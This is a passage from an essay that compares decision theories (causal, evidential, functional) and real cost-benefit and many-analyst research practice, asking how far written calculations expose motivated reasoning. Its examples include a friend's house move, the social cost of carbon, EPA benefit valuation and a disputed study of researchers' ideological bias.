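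Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of CDT also imagine impossible things, because they picture the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz answers that they don't have to. A causal decision theorist who asks what would happen if Nora took one box can imagine a Nora whose decision function returns "one box", which is possible. Schwarz also suggests that followers of FDT could likewise suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", since such agents could exist. That would avoid the impossibility, but Nora would then have to say what kind of agent she means, which raises Anscombe's problem about descriptions again.

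Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs theories of impossible suppositions and of when two algorithms are similar, and that nobody has a full version of either. They still think it is clear what a follower of FDT should assume in the cases they discuss. That seems fair for exact copies, but it doesn't help with Tom's case.

### The argument in 2026

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which argues that FDT has no answer even to Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. The blogger thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether a different algorithm that merely tracks the agent's would also have changed if the agent's had returned something else.

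The obvious repair is to use ordinary evidence, so that an agent asks how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm takes one box. But this turns FDT into a kind of EDT. If a predictor bases its prediction on a gene that is common among people who take two boxes, the repaired theory recommends taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, it recommends abstaining. Supporters of FDT reject both answers. They could count only evidence about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. But Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks people for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The repaired theory would then recommend abstaining again.

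Some defenders of FDT have responded by giving up on a general definition of "the same algorithm". They treat two processes as equivalent if someone can write a rule for translating between them and the rule survives testing. MacAskill's two calculators count as equivalent because "add or remove the minus sign" turns one display into the other. On this approach, an agent starts with CDT's recommendation. She then looks for processes in the world that she can translate into her own decisions, estimates how likely each translation is to be right, and departs from CDT only if that has a higher expected payoff. She tests a translation by looking for a case where it gives the wrong result.

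This would make FDT much easier to audit. In the game with Tom, *q* becomes the chance that "Tom does what Nora does" holds up under testing, and the friend who is moving can help test it. He might remember that Tom turned up to paint his kitchen last spring and Nora didn't. The search for links is the weak point, because Nora looks only for ones she could gain from. This is efficient for an honest agent, since links that don't affect her payoff don't matter to her decision. But Kunda thinks people reach the conclusions they want through a biased search for useful reasons, and Nora also decides how hard to test what she finds.

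Demski replied differently in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He said that FDT was partly vague by design, because it was an umbrella term for several related theories, and that the deepest problems about algorithms affect EDT and CDT too. He prefers a more definite relative, updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy with the highest expected value according to the agent's beliefs before she observed anything (her prior). MacAskill objected that this theory would require someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches to order avocado even after finding that she prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy by her prior is "order whichever you turn out to like".

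That answers the objection about sandwiches, but Nora still has to choose the prior. Demski thinks nobody should state a decision problem without a well-defined account of how agents come to be in it. Nora could describe hers as a problem for people whose friends ask for help, or for people who get a rare ticket. If she reasons from before anyone asked her for help, she would have wanted to be someone her friends could count on, but if she reasons from after she promised and before the ticket arrived, she might have wanted an escape clause.

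### Putting the assumptions on a graph

MacDermott and colleagues offer a way to write such assumptions down. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has points for the decision, the prediction and the payoff, with arrows showing what affects what. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism for each point, which determines how that point responds to the things that affect it. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. One arrow runs from her rule to her decision, and another runs from her rule to the predictor's way of predicting, which in turn affects the prediction.

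The theories then differ in how an agent models her choice. A follower of EDT treats her decision as evidence about the rule that produced it, and so about the prediction. A follower of CDT imagines changing only the decision, which leaves her rule and the prediction as they were. A follower of FDT imagines changing the rule, which changes the prediction too.

The graphs let other people check Nora's reasoning. If she sets her rule when she wants Tom to help but sets her act when she wants to skip, anyone who compares the two graphs can see that she switched. A reader can also point to an arrow and ask her to justify it.

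The graphs also show that FDT combines two ideas that a person could accept separately. The first is to choose a rule without taking account of what one has observed. The second is to treat logical links, such as the link between two copies of a program, as if they were causes. MacDermott and colleagues describe an "updateless" CDT that has only the first idea. Its followers take one box even when both are transparent and they can see the million, because their rule influenced the predictor. They would presumably pay the driver who rescued them from the desert for the same reason. But they defect against a twin, since one twin's rule has no physical effect on the other's. Researchers could in principle gather the data this theory needs with the same kind of randomised trial as for ordinary CDT, assigning rules instead of acts.

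This matters for the claim that choosing policies guards against special pleading. Most of the protection came from choosing a rule as if one didn't yet know which situation one was in, and Nora can choose that way without estimating *q*. MacDermott and colleagues also think that an updateless version of EDT, which needs only observed correlations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

The user still has to decide which arrows to draw in the causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent and her twin run the same source code. In the first, changing her rule means changing only how her own copy of the code turns out, so there is no arrow from her rule to her twin's, and the shared code explains why the rules match. In the second, it means changing how the code turns out everywhere, so there is an arrow, and it leads followers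 of FDT to cooperate. Nora can likewise draw or omit an arrow from her rule to Tom's. She has no experiment to settle which is right, so the graph will show only what she chose.

### Which cases count as similar

A follower of EDT has to estimate how often Tom's choices match Nora's, but she doesn't have to explain why they match. To make the estimate, she has to decide which choices to count. Suppose the two made the same choice on 27 of the 30 occasions (90%) when both had promised something. They matched on 6 out of 10 choices in the past year, and on 2 out of 4 when the promise clashed with something fun. Only the first rate is above the two-thirds she needs in order to help.

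Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The cases most like this Saturday are the most relevant, but she has only four, and one more match among them would have raised the rate to 75% and changed her answer. If she counts only cases exactly like this one, she has no data.

Still, Nora and her friend would be arguing about events they can count, and they could agree on the reference class before anyone offered her a ticket. EDT also removes one opportunity for special pleading. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that EDT's formula gives the same answer however someone divides up the possible states of the world, and that EDT is much less sensitive than many versions of CDT to how someone sets out the problem.

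### Knowing one's own mind

The harder thing for a follower of EDT to judge is how much she learns from her own act. The reply that a smoker can feel her craving before she lights up is a simple form of the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s.

Suppose 1,000 people crave cigarettes and 1,000 don't (all figures here are invented). The lesion is present in 80% of those with the craving and 10% of those without it. The smokers are 900 of the people with the craving and 100 of the others.

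| | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| People without it | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Everyone | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

Someone who already knows that she has the craving has an 80% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes, so if she follows EDT, she may as well smoke. Smoking looks like very bad news only in the group as a whole, where people with the craving are not considered separately.

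Eells applied this to Newcomb's problem as well. He argued that whatever the agent's choice and the prediction have in common can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires. If T is a full description of those beliefs and desires, A her act and S the state of the world, then

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

Once she knows T, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT would. The name comes from an imaginary case in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has filled the box. Because T describes her own mind rather than a sensation, philosophers sometimes call it a "metatickle".

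The same argument would let Nora skip. She knows how much she wants to see this band, so she can tell herself that her decision will reveal nothing more about what Tom will do. The argument can work even if her decision still reveals something. If their choices match 80% of the time, Tom has an 80% chance of helping if she helps and a 20% chance if she doesn't, a gap of 60 percentage points. If knowing what she wants removes half of that gap, the remaining 30 points are less than the third she needs.

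Critics have attacked the assumption of self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis objected that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose according to them. Paul Horwich added that a person might know what she believes and wants but not how she gets from these to a choice, so her choice could still surprise her.

The psychology of rationalisation strengthens these objections. Dana, who kept the newspaper seller's $20 bill, didn't see that wanting the money was shaping her reasons. Her act is still evidence, because someone like her learns something about herself from what she does, or would if she were honest. But she would sincerely claim to know her own mind, and nobody else could easily prove her wrong. The tickle defence is therefore least reliable for people like Dana, who have the most use for it as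 an excuse.

Later philosophers tried to explain how an agent comes to know her own mind. In a model that Brian Skyrms developed and Simon Huttegger adapted, she learns about herself by deliberating. She starts with some probability of choosing each act. As she leans towards one of them, she treats that leaning as evidence about the world, recalculates the expected utilities, and moves towards whichever act now has the higher expected utility. If the acts are A1 and A2, her probability of choosing A2 changes at a rate proportional to EU(A2) − EU(A1).

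Khan finds that in Newcomb's problem this process ends with the agent taking both boxes, however the tickle works in detail. In some other problems, the details change the result. Khan also proves that, for a broad class of problems with two acts and two states, anyone can work out in advance whether the details matter. An auditor could use that result to tell which of Nora's assumptions are worth arguing about.

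### Causal maps and lists of options

CDT has free inputs that the game with Tom mostly hid. David Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, gave one of the standard versions of the theory. It uses what he called dependency hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of these is a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. If the possible hypotheses are K₁, K₂ and so on, the expected utility of an act A is

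EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

When Nora estimated the chance that her friend would find out about the concert, she was dividing her belief between two rough dependency hypotheses. In one, skipping leads to a photograph that her friend sees, and in the other it doesn't. A maximally specific hypothesis would also cover Tom's back, the friend's flat and whatever else Nora cares about. Nobody can write a hypothesis that complete, so she has to decide which effects to leave out.

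Nora can make her act seem irrelevant by dividing up the possibilities badly. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that Saturday will turn out well, worth 10, and a 30% chance that it will turn out badly, worth 0. Helping and skipping then both have an expected utility of 7. This is the mistake of the student who decided that he needn't study because he would either pass or fail. Lewis ruled it out by requiring the possibilities to be dependency hypotheses, and later causal decision theorists found formulas that give the same answer however someone divides the possibilities. An outsider who knows about the mistake can catch it, but Nora might not notice it.

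People can also disagree about what causes what. *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* raises the possibility that in Newcomb's problem the causal facts are not what orthodox causal decision theorists assume, which would explain why CDT and EDT seem to disagree. The idea goes back to Nozick's original paper. If an agent's choice counted as a cause of the prediction, a follower of CDT could take one box. In ordinary life people can usually settle such questions by trying things out. If Nora could have written "I'll be there at nine" in a group chat, her helping might have affected whether Tom helped, and she could have checked what he did after similar messages.

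All three theories also require the user to list the options. Nora has been comparing a full day of carrying boxes with not turning up at all. She hasn't considered helping until two o'clock and then going to the concert. She wouldn't discover this option by doing the arithmetic, though her friend would probably think of it.

### Death in Damascus

CDT's recommendation can also depend on what the agent expects herself to do. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city she will be in, his predictions are perfect, and he must go to the city he predicted. She values her life at $1,000.

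Under CDT, she should do the opposite of whatever she is confident she will do. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she thinks there is a 90% chance that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so she should flee. But if she becomes 90% sure that she will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99, so she should stay.

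Causal decision theorists disagree about what follows. James Joyce thinks that she should keep revising her expectations until the two options look equally good, which happens when her probability of staying is 50.05%, and that she may then choose either. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles what she should believe at that point, but not what she should do. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) defends the theory, arguing that a person's deliberation can itself give her new information and that instability is "not a source of difficulty" for the theory.

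CDT leaves more to the agent's judgment in this case than EDT and FDT do. Followers of those two theories expect to meet Death wherever they go, so they stay and save the dollar.

Adding an option doesn't always help a follower of CDT either. In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, moving to Aleppo is free, and the woman can pay $1 to have her destination decided by a coin that Death can't predict. Buying the coin would give her an even chance of living. But if she follows CDT, at least one of the two cities always looks worth $500 or more to her, and the coin looks worth only $499, so she doesn't buy it.

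Nora could face a mild version of the same instability. Suppose her friend judges her well and checks up on people only when he senses that they will let him down. If he checks, he has a 20% chance of catching her. If she is sure she will skip, the chance of discovery is 20% and she should help. If she is sure she will help, he won't be checking, so under CDT she should skip. The chance of discovery was the one input an outsider could verify, but it now depends on what Nora expects of herself. She can lower it, and so justify skipping, by feeling confident that she is reliable.

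### From underspecified to easily abused

MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog show that FDT leaves much undefined, but none of them shows that people exploit this. And if FDT is, as Bentham's Bulldog complains, only "a collection of suggestions" that almost never gives a definite answer, then it can't recommend that Nora skip, and she has to add something of her own before she can use it as an excuse.

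Her own judgment makes a difference only in some cases. Any sensible estimate of *q* would be close to 1 if Tom were an exact copy of her, and close to 0 if he were a coin-tossing machine. The vagueness helps her when reasonable people could put *q* on either side of one third, as they probably could for the real Tom.

Even then, if Nora argues *q* down to zero, she only reaches the answer an honest follower of CDT would have reached, so her friend is no worse off than under CDT. FDT is more dangerous than CDT when someone exaggerates the link between her choice and other people's, because she can weigh the supposed benefits of their choices against the visible harm of her own. Nora might say that thousands of people reason as she does, and that if they all refused to help with moves, everyone would learn to book a van. A follower of CDT couldn't count those other refusals unless hers caused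 them. A careful listener could still object that each refusal would also let down another friend.

Precision can help a rationaliser too. "There's only a 9% chance he'll find out" may work better for Nora than a speech about her decision function. Her friend can challenge the 9%, but he might accept it because it sounds like something she looked up.

Ethical Systems says that vague rules encourage motivated reasoning. This gives some support to the idea that FDT is easier to abuse, though the advice concerns workplace rules, not decision theories. To test the idea more directly, researchers could have people play the game with Tom for real money, and ask some of them to estimate *q*, some *p* and some *d*. Before collecting the estimates, they could tell half of each group that they would be paid more for skipping if their estimate justified it. If this offer shifted estimates of *q* more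 than estimates of *p* or *d*, relative to the change needed to reverse the decision, that would be evidence that FDT's vagueness makes it easier to rationalise with.

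## What economic models can hide

For decades, government economists have published cost-benefit analyses of dams, power stations and pollution rules, and people who dislike the results have read them closely. This has been an unintended test of the claim that written calculations expose bias. It shows what critics can find in a written calculation and what they tend to miss.

### The same damage at different rates

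Suppose that a factory's emissions will do $1,000 of damage in 100 years. To find out how much it is worth spending today to prevent that, an analyst converts the damage to its present value:

PV = D / (1 + r)^t

Here D is the damage, *t* the number of years until it happens, and *r* the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $138 |
| 3% | $52 |
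| 7% | $1.15 |

A $100 filter that prevents the damage is a good buy at a discount rate of 2% but a waste of money at 3%. At 7%, preventing the damage is worth only a small fraction of the filter's price. The arithmetic is correct in every row, so recomputing it would not help anyone choose a rate.

Some of the argument over the discount rate is about facts. Circular A-4, the US government's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, gives default rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% rate is roughly what savers earned on government bonds after inflation, and the 7% rate is roughly what private investments earned before tax. A critic can look up whether those returns have changed.

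But when the damage will fall on people who aren't born yet, many economists build the rate from parts, using a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

In this formula, *g* is how fast people's consumption grows, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year further in the future. If *g* is 2% and η is 1, the discount rate is 2% when δ is zero and 3% when δ is 1%. An analyst can therefore cut the estimated damage from $138 to $52 just by deciding that later people matter slightly less. No measurement of the economy could show that she was wrong, and few readers of a pollution rule would realise that she had made a moral judgment.

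### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate in dollars of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it since 2008 to value the benefits of cutting emissions. The usual figures are about $43 under President Obama, $1 to $8 in Donald Trump's first term, and $190 under President Biden.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lets readers see where much of the variation in those numbers came from. Someone who saw only the numbers might conclude that economists can produce any answer a president wants.

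| Estimate | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Obama | everyone's | 2.5% | $50 |
| 2019, Trump | Americans' only | 3% | $8 |
| 2019, Trump | Americans' only | 7% | $1 |
| 2021, Biden | everyone's | 2.5% | $89 |
| 2023, Biden | everyone's | 2.5% | $140 |
| 2023, Biden | everyone's | 1.5% | $380 |

The Obama and Biden estimates in the table are for a tonne emitted in 2030. The $190 figure is for a tonne emitted in 2020, at a discount rate of 2%.

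Little of the fall under Trump came from new science, because his officials used models and assumptions similar to those of their predecessors. Obama's $43 and Trump's $8 both use a 3% discount rate, so most of the drop came from ignoring damage outside the United States. Raising the rate to 7% then cut the estimate from $8 to $1. Together, the two choices made carbon look about forty times less harmful, though these proportions are rough because the estimates use the dollars of different years.

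New science mattered more when the estimate rose than when it fell. With the discount rate held at 2.5%, the estimate for 2030 rose 57%, from $89 in 2021 to $140 in 2023. Most of that increase probably reflects newer models, although the 2023 estimate also used a revised method of discounting. Cutting the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% had a much larger effect, raising the estimate from $140 to $380.

The differences are large enough to reverse a decision. A rule that cost companies $30 for each tonne it saved would have passed under Obama, failed under Trump and passed again under Biden.

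There are respectable arguments both for counting damage worldwide and for counting only damage to the United States. People who prefer the global figure argue that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States cuts its own. Others doubt that many countries would do so, and think that American agencies should work for Americans. The 2003 guidance told analysts to focus on domestic effects. A 2023 revision recommended global estimates and a 2% discount rate for long-term effects, but in January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to return to the 2003 version.

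This weakens an important premise of the case for economic frameworks, that somebody else sets the inputs in advance. A shared figure does restrain an official who wants a lower discount rate to help justify a rule she favours. But the people who set the figure work for a president, who also favours some rules. The pattern could reflect rationalisation at the national level, or it could reflect honest disagreement between presidents about how much foreigners and future generations matter. An auditor could not tell from the calculations which explanation was right.

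In May 2025 the White House went further, with a memo telling agencies to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage unless it was "plainly required in their governing statutes" (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Jeffrey Clark, who wrote the memo, expected such cases to number "zero to none". An agency that leaves carbon out of its total gets the same answer as if it had priced carbon at zero, which is lower than any estimate in the table, but no official has to defend that price.

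### Damage in a world nobody has seen

Some economists had attacked these numbers for different reasons. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that we learn "very little" from the models behind the social cost of carbon, and that they give a false impression of knowledge and precision.

Besides the discount rate, Pindyck mainly criticised the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of income. He thinks modellers have almost no theory or evidence for choosing its shape. Suppose, for illustration, that 2.5°C of warming would reduce world income by 2%. If the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise, 5°C would reduce it by 8%. If the loss grows with the fourth power, 5°C would reduce it by 32%. Both curves fit the 2.5°C figure, and nobody has observed a modern economy after 5°C of warming. A reader who saw only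 the final dollar figure would not know how much it depended on the choice of exponent.

Modellers usually deal with uncertain inputs by running the model thousands of times with different values and reporting a range. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), Pindyck argued that this gains nothing if the modeller doesn't know how likely each value is, because she is then guessing the probabilities instead of the values.

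The 2023 estimates drew on newer research, so some of his complaints may apply less now. His worry about extreme warming is harder to answer. He wanted governments to think openly about how bad a catastrophe might be and roughly how likely it is, as someone does when deciding whether to buy insurance. He didn't conclude that carbon does no harm or that governments should wait for better models.

### Costs in dollars, health in words

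In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar complaint about its own work but drew a very different lesson. For decades it had put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particle pollution. Most of that value came from preventing early deaths.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) explains how economists put a dollar value on preventing a death. If people will pay an average of $10 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, 100,000 of them would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

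The EPA announced that it would stop doing this in a rule on gas turbines that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes as routine. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) says that its earlier practice often gave the public "a false sense of precision". It will still count tons of pollution, but will not put a dollar value on the benefits until it trusts its models more. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the change would cover every proposal from the agency's air office.

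The complaint has some basis. The EPA's analysts sometimes used one average value for each ton of pollution, even though a ton released beside a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. The agency's publicity could also be one-sided. When it tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024, its press release cited "up to" 4,500 fewer early deaths and "as much as" $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, but omitted the lower end of the range.

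Still, the agency did not hold cost estimates to the same standard. Its turbine analysis lists discount rates among the reasons for distrusting health estimates, then reports that the rule will save companies $33.8 million to $87.0 million up to 2032 at a 3% discount rate, or $6.0 million to $27.5 million at 7%. Each range reflects the assumption that companies will build two to four large, efficient turbines every five years. Hubbell and Krupnick object that the analysis has only six lines on uncertainty about costs and does not quantify it.

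They also dispute that the EPA used to hide its uncertainty. Its benefits software routinely produces a range of results as well as a best estimate, and its analysts published figures based on rival studies and different assumptions. Hubbell led the team that developed the software, so he has a stake in its reputation, but the code is open source and anyone can check it.

A reader can fill in part of what is missing by adding up the EPA's yearly emissions figures, which give a change in nitrogen oxides of between 765 tons less and 220 tons more by 2032, compared with the old rule. She can't tell from this range whether the air will be cleaner or dirtier, and she has no way to weigh either result against millions of dollars in savings. Health benefits were significant in the agency's earlier work on turbines. According to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, a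 news report, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) valued them at $27 million to $92 million a year. That analysis was for a stricter version of the rule, which would have had its own costs, so those benefits can't simply be subtracted from the savings.

The EPA says it still takes health into account. "Not monetizing does not equal not considering", a spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026), and the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, made the same point, according to ABC News (2026). Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR, in a report that GBH republished, that no court has required the agency to weigh costs and benefits in any particular way. Some of the agency's rules on hazardous pollutants already describe health benefits without pricing them.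 The law professor Richard Revesz replied that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when costs have one.

To apply Schwitzgebel and Ellis's second test, we can ask whether uncertainty would have seemed a good enough reason to drop a number that favoured weaker rules. The agency kept its uncertain estimates of savings but dropped its uncertain estimates of health benefits, which suggests that it would not. An official might sincerely believe that the health estimates are much less certain than the cost estimates, but then she should be able to show how much less certain they are, and the turbine analysis doesn't show this.

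### Forecasts that met their outcomes

It will be a long time before anyone can check an estimate of climate damage in 2126. Cost forecasts for bridges and railways are better test cases, because people can compare them with the final bill once construction ends.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, compares forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public investments of eight types. On average, projects cost 39% more than planners had forecast when they decided to build. The average overrun was 24% for roads, 40% for railways and 96% for dams. Benefits usually fell short as well, and for railways they were 34% lower than forecast.

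Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $100 million and bring $140 million in benefits. If their forecasts were wrong by the average amount for railways, it would cost $140 million and its benefits would be about $92 million. The analysis that justified building it would have looked sound and stated every assumption in writing, but the public would have lost $48 million.

Honest mistakes alone might produce about as many pleasant surprises as unpleasant ones. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that the forecasts are biased, mainly because planners may be too optimistic or may want to get a project approved. But part of the pattern could arise even if planners are unbiased. If a government compares twenty honest but imprecise forecasts and builds the five projects that look best, it will tend to choose projects whose forecasts were too optimistic. That alone would produce disappointing results,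 though probably not a 96% overrun on dams.

Writing down their inputs did not stop planners from making errors in the same direction for decades. Readers could see each forecast, but they could see the bias only after somebody compared hundreds of forecasts with what happened. Meehl wanted clinicians to keep the same kind of tally of their exceptions. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend adjusting new forecasts for the average error on similar past projects, having them independently audited, and giving forecasters something to lose if they are badly wrong.

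### One dataset and 71 teams

Planners and agency economists work for people who want particular answers. Academics usually have more freedom, but they have political opinions and make many small decisions that their readers never hear about.

In 2018, the sociologist Nate Breznau and two colleagues began recruiting researchers for an experiment on this. They gave 71 teams, with 158 people in total, the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then extended it in whatever way it thought best.

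The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models in total, and no two teams got the same set of numbers. Most estimates were close to zero. But in the lowest tenth of estimates, a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population cut support for social programmes by about 7 points or more, and in the highest tenth it raised support by at least 5 points.

The organisers had asked everyone beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to sort the teams into 31 pro-immigration teams, 9 anti-immigration teams (those with at least one member who opposed immigration) and 31 moderate teams. After adjusting for each team's size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, they found that the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 8.5 points more positive than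 the anti-immigration teams' estimates, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the result) of 3.1 points.

Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of this gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into a single score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by new arrivals
- whether to use a method that allows for people being grouped by country and year
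- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the 2016 survey

A referee reading a single paper would have little reason to object to any of these. The teams combined them in 58 ways. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones.

Breznau and his original colleagues had looked at the same data and concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. But they had compared teams while holding their research designs fixed. If opinions affect results by affecting the design, holding the design fixed hides that effect. Similarly, someone who wanted to know whether impatient people drive faster could not find out by comparing only drivers who pressed the accelerator equally hard.

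Borjas and Breznau call their own evidence exploratory. Researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the data don't show which models the teams tried and discarded. A team might have searched for the answer it wanted, or it might have stopped looking when it found a result that made sense to its members. The second would be closer to Kunda's description of people who think they are being objective.

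### The four teams that didn't count

Later in 2026, two other sociologists, Auspurg and Brüderl, went through the published data and code for their paper *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They got the same numbers as Borjas and Breznau, but found that the link between opinions and results depended on how Borjas and Breznau had sorted the teams by discipline.

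Borjas and Breznau's adjustment compares teams only with others in the same category, so the result can depend on how the analyst sorts them. Suppose a category contains one pro-immigration team, which reports an effect of +3, and one moderate team, which reports −1, so the gap between them is 4 points. A second pro-immigration team then reports −5. If the analyst puts it in the same category, the pro-immigration average falls to −1 and the gap disappears. If she gives it its own category, there is no other team to compare it with, so the gap stays at 4.

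In the real data, four teams were alone in this way. They contributed 80 estimates that ran against the claimed pattern, but these had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that the four teams counted, the link was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as the original experiment's organisers had.

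*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the reanalysis, adds that the link was close to zero before the adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau defend that adjustment by pointing out that a researcher's training may shape both her politics and her methods. That is a good reason to adjust, but it doesn't explain why training would have hidden the link instead of exaggerating it. A commenter on the post raises the more basic problem that it isn't obvious what a supporter of immigration would want to find. Some libertarians, for example, like immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state.

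Both pairs tried to show that their conclusion didn't depend on one convenient model. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a link in 88% of them, by a fairly lenient standard. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a link in only three. Each pair still had to decide which versions were reasonable, even though running every reasonable version is supposed to remove the analyst's choice.

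Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that no correction is needed. The dispute may partly be over the word "error". Their *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) describe the categories, so the sorting was deliberate. But the finding is still fragile, because it disappears when four of the 71 teams are counted.

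In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman also points out that the original paper starred results that chance alone would produce less than 10% of the time, while a table in the reply used a 20% threshold. Commenters told him that economists often use 10%, but nobody defended 20%. Gelman dislikes all such thresholds and thinks a noisy result can still be some evidence. He would have preferred Borjas and Breznau to say openly that their data were noisy.

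The experiment is weak evidence that researchers' politics influenced their results, but good evidence that researchers had plenty of freedom to influence them. Competent people with the same data and no client produced estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a reader who saw only one team's paper would not have known about the other estimates.

### What the paper trail is worth

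Defenders of economic frameworks can point out that critics found all these problems by reading documents. Critics could separate the discount rate from the choice of whose damage to count because officials had recorded both. Auspurg and Brüderl could find four missing teams because Borjas and Breznau had posted their data and code. Borjas and Breznau had also corrected the recorded sizes of two teams in the original experiment's public data. Someone who doubts Nora's estimate of how many people share her decision function has no comparable data to check.

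This is a substantial advantage, even if the dispute never ends. Two people who start with figures of $8 and $190 can discover that they disagree about how much weight to give foreigners and people born in the next century, and can then argue about that directly.

A published record can also constrain later officials. Joe Goffman, who led the EPA's air office under Biden, told Bloomberg Law that the agency's earlier figures already make a strong public case for strict limits on fine particles, and that Zeldin will have to overcome that case if he weakens the limits. Outsiders can also fill gaps. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, in addition to climate damage. But producing such an estimate takes a research institute, and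 the agency is free to ignore it.

The advantage comes more from publishing than from economics, though. The immigration teams weren't using CDT or doing cost-benefit analysis, and scientists in many fields now share data and code. An economist who keeps her spreadsheet private doesn't get the advantage, and a follower of FDT would get some of it by publishing her evidence about whose decisions were linked to hers, if anyone knew what evidence to ask for.

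Readers also have to be willing to object to conclusions they like. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which researchers reviewed invented or altered studies without knowing that others had received a version with the same design but a different conclusion. In the older one, left-leaning psychologists rated a paper on student protesters higher when it found that the protesters were psychologically healthier than other students. In the newer one, Norwegian researchers thought a study was better designed when its conclusion suited the liberal left. Because the experimenters assigned the conclusions at random, these results are stronger evidence of bias than anything in the dispute over the 71 teams, and they concern reviewers, who are supposed to catch bias in others.

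One way round this is to ask several people for an answer before anybody knows the result. Researchers call this a many-analyst study, and the immigration experiment was one. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) reports another, in which 146 teams estimated the effect of the same immigration policy three times, with less freedom each time. Giving the teams already cleaned data brought their answers closer together, but telling them to use the same research design did not. Cleaning involves deciding, for example, which people to leave out and how to handle missing answers, and published papers often describe it in only a sentence or two.

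Such studies are too expensive for most decisions. Borjas and Breznau expect AI to make it much easier for a researcher to search for a design that gives the answer she wants, but they think AI might also learn to spot ideological bias. AI could presumably make independent second analyses easier too.

Nora can do a small version for free by giving three acquaintances the facts about the move, the van drivers and the ticket, without telling them which way she is leaning or showing them her 95%. If all three think her friend would struggle to find a driver, she has learned something about her own estimate. She has to choose all three before she hears any answers, and not ask anyone else afterwards.

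## Experiments on self-deception and excuses

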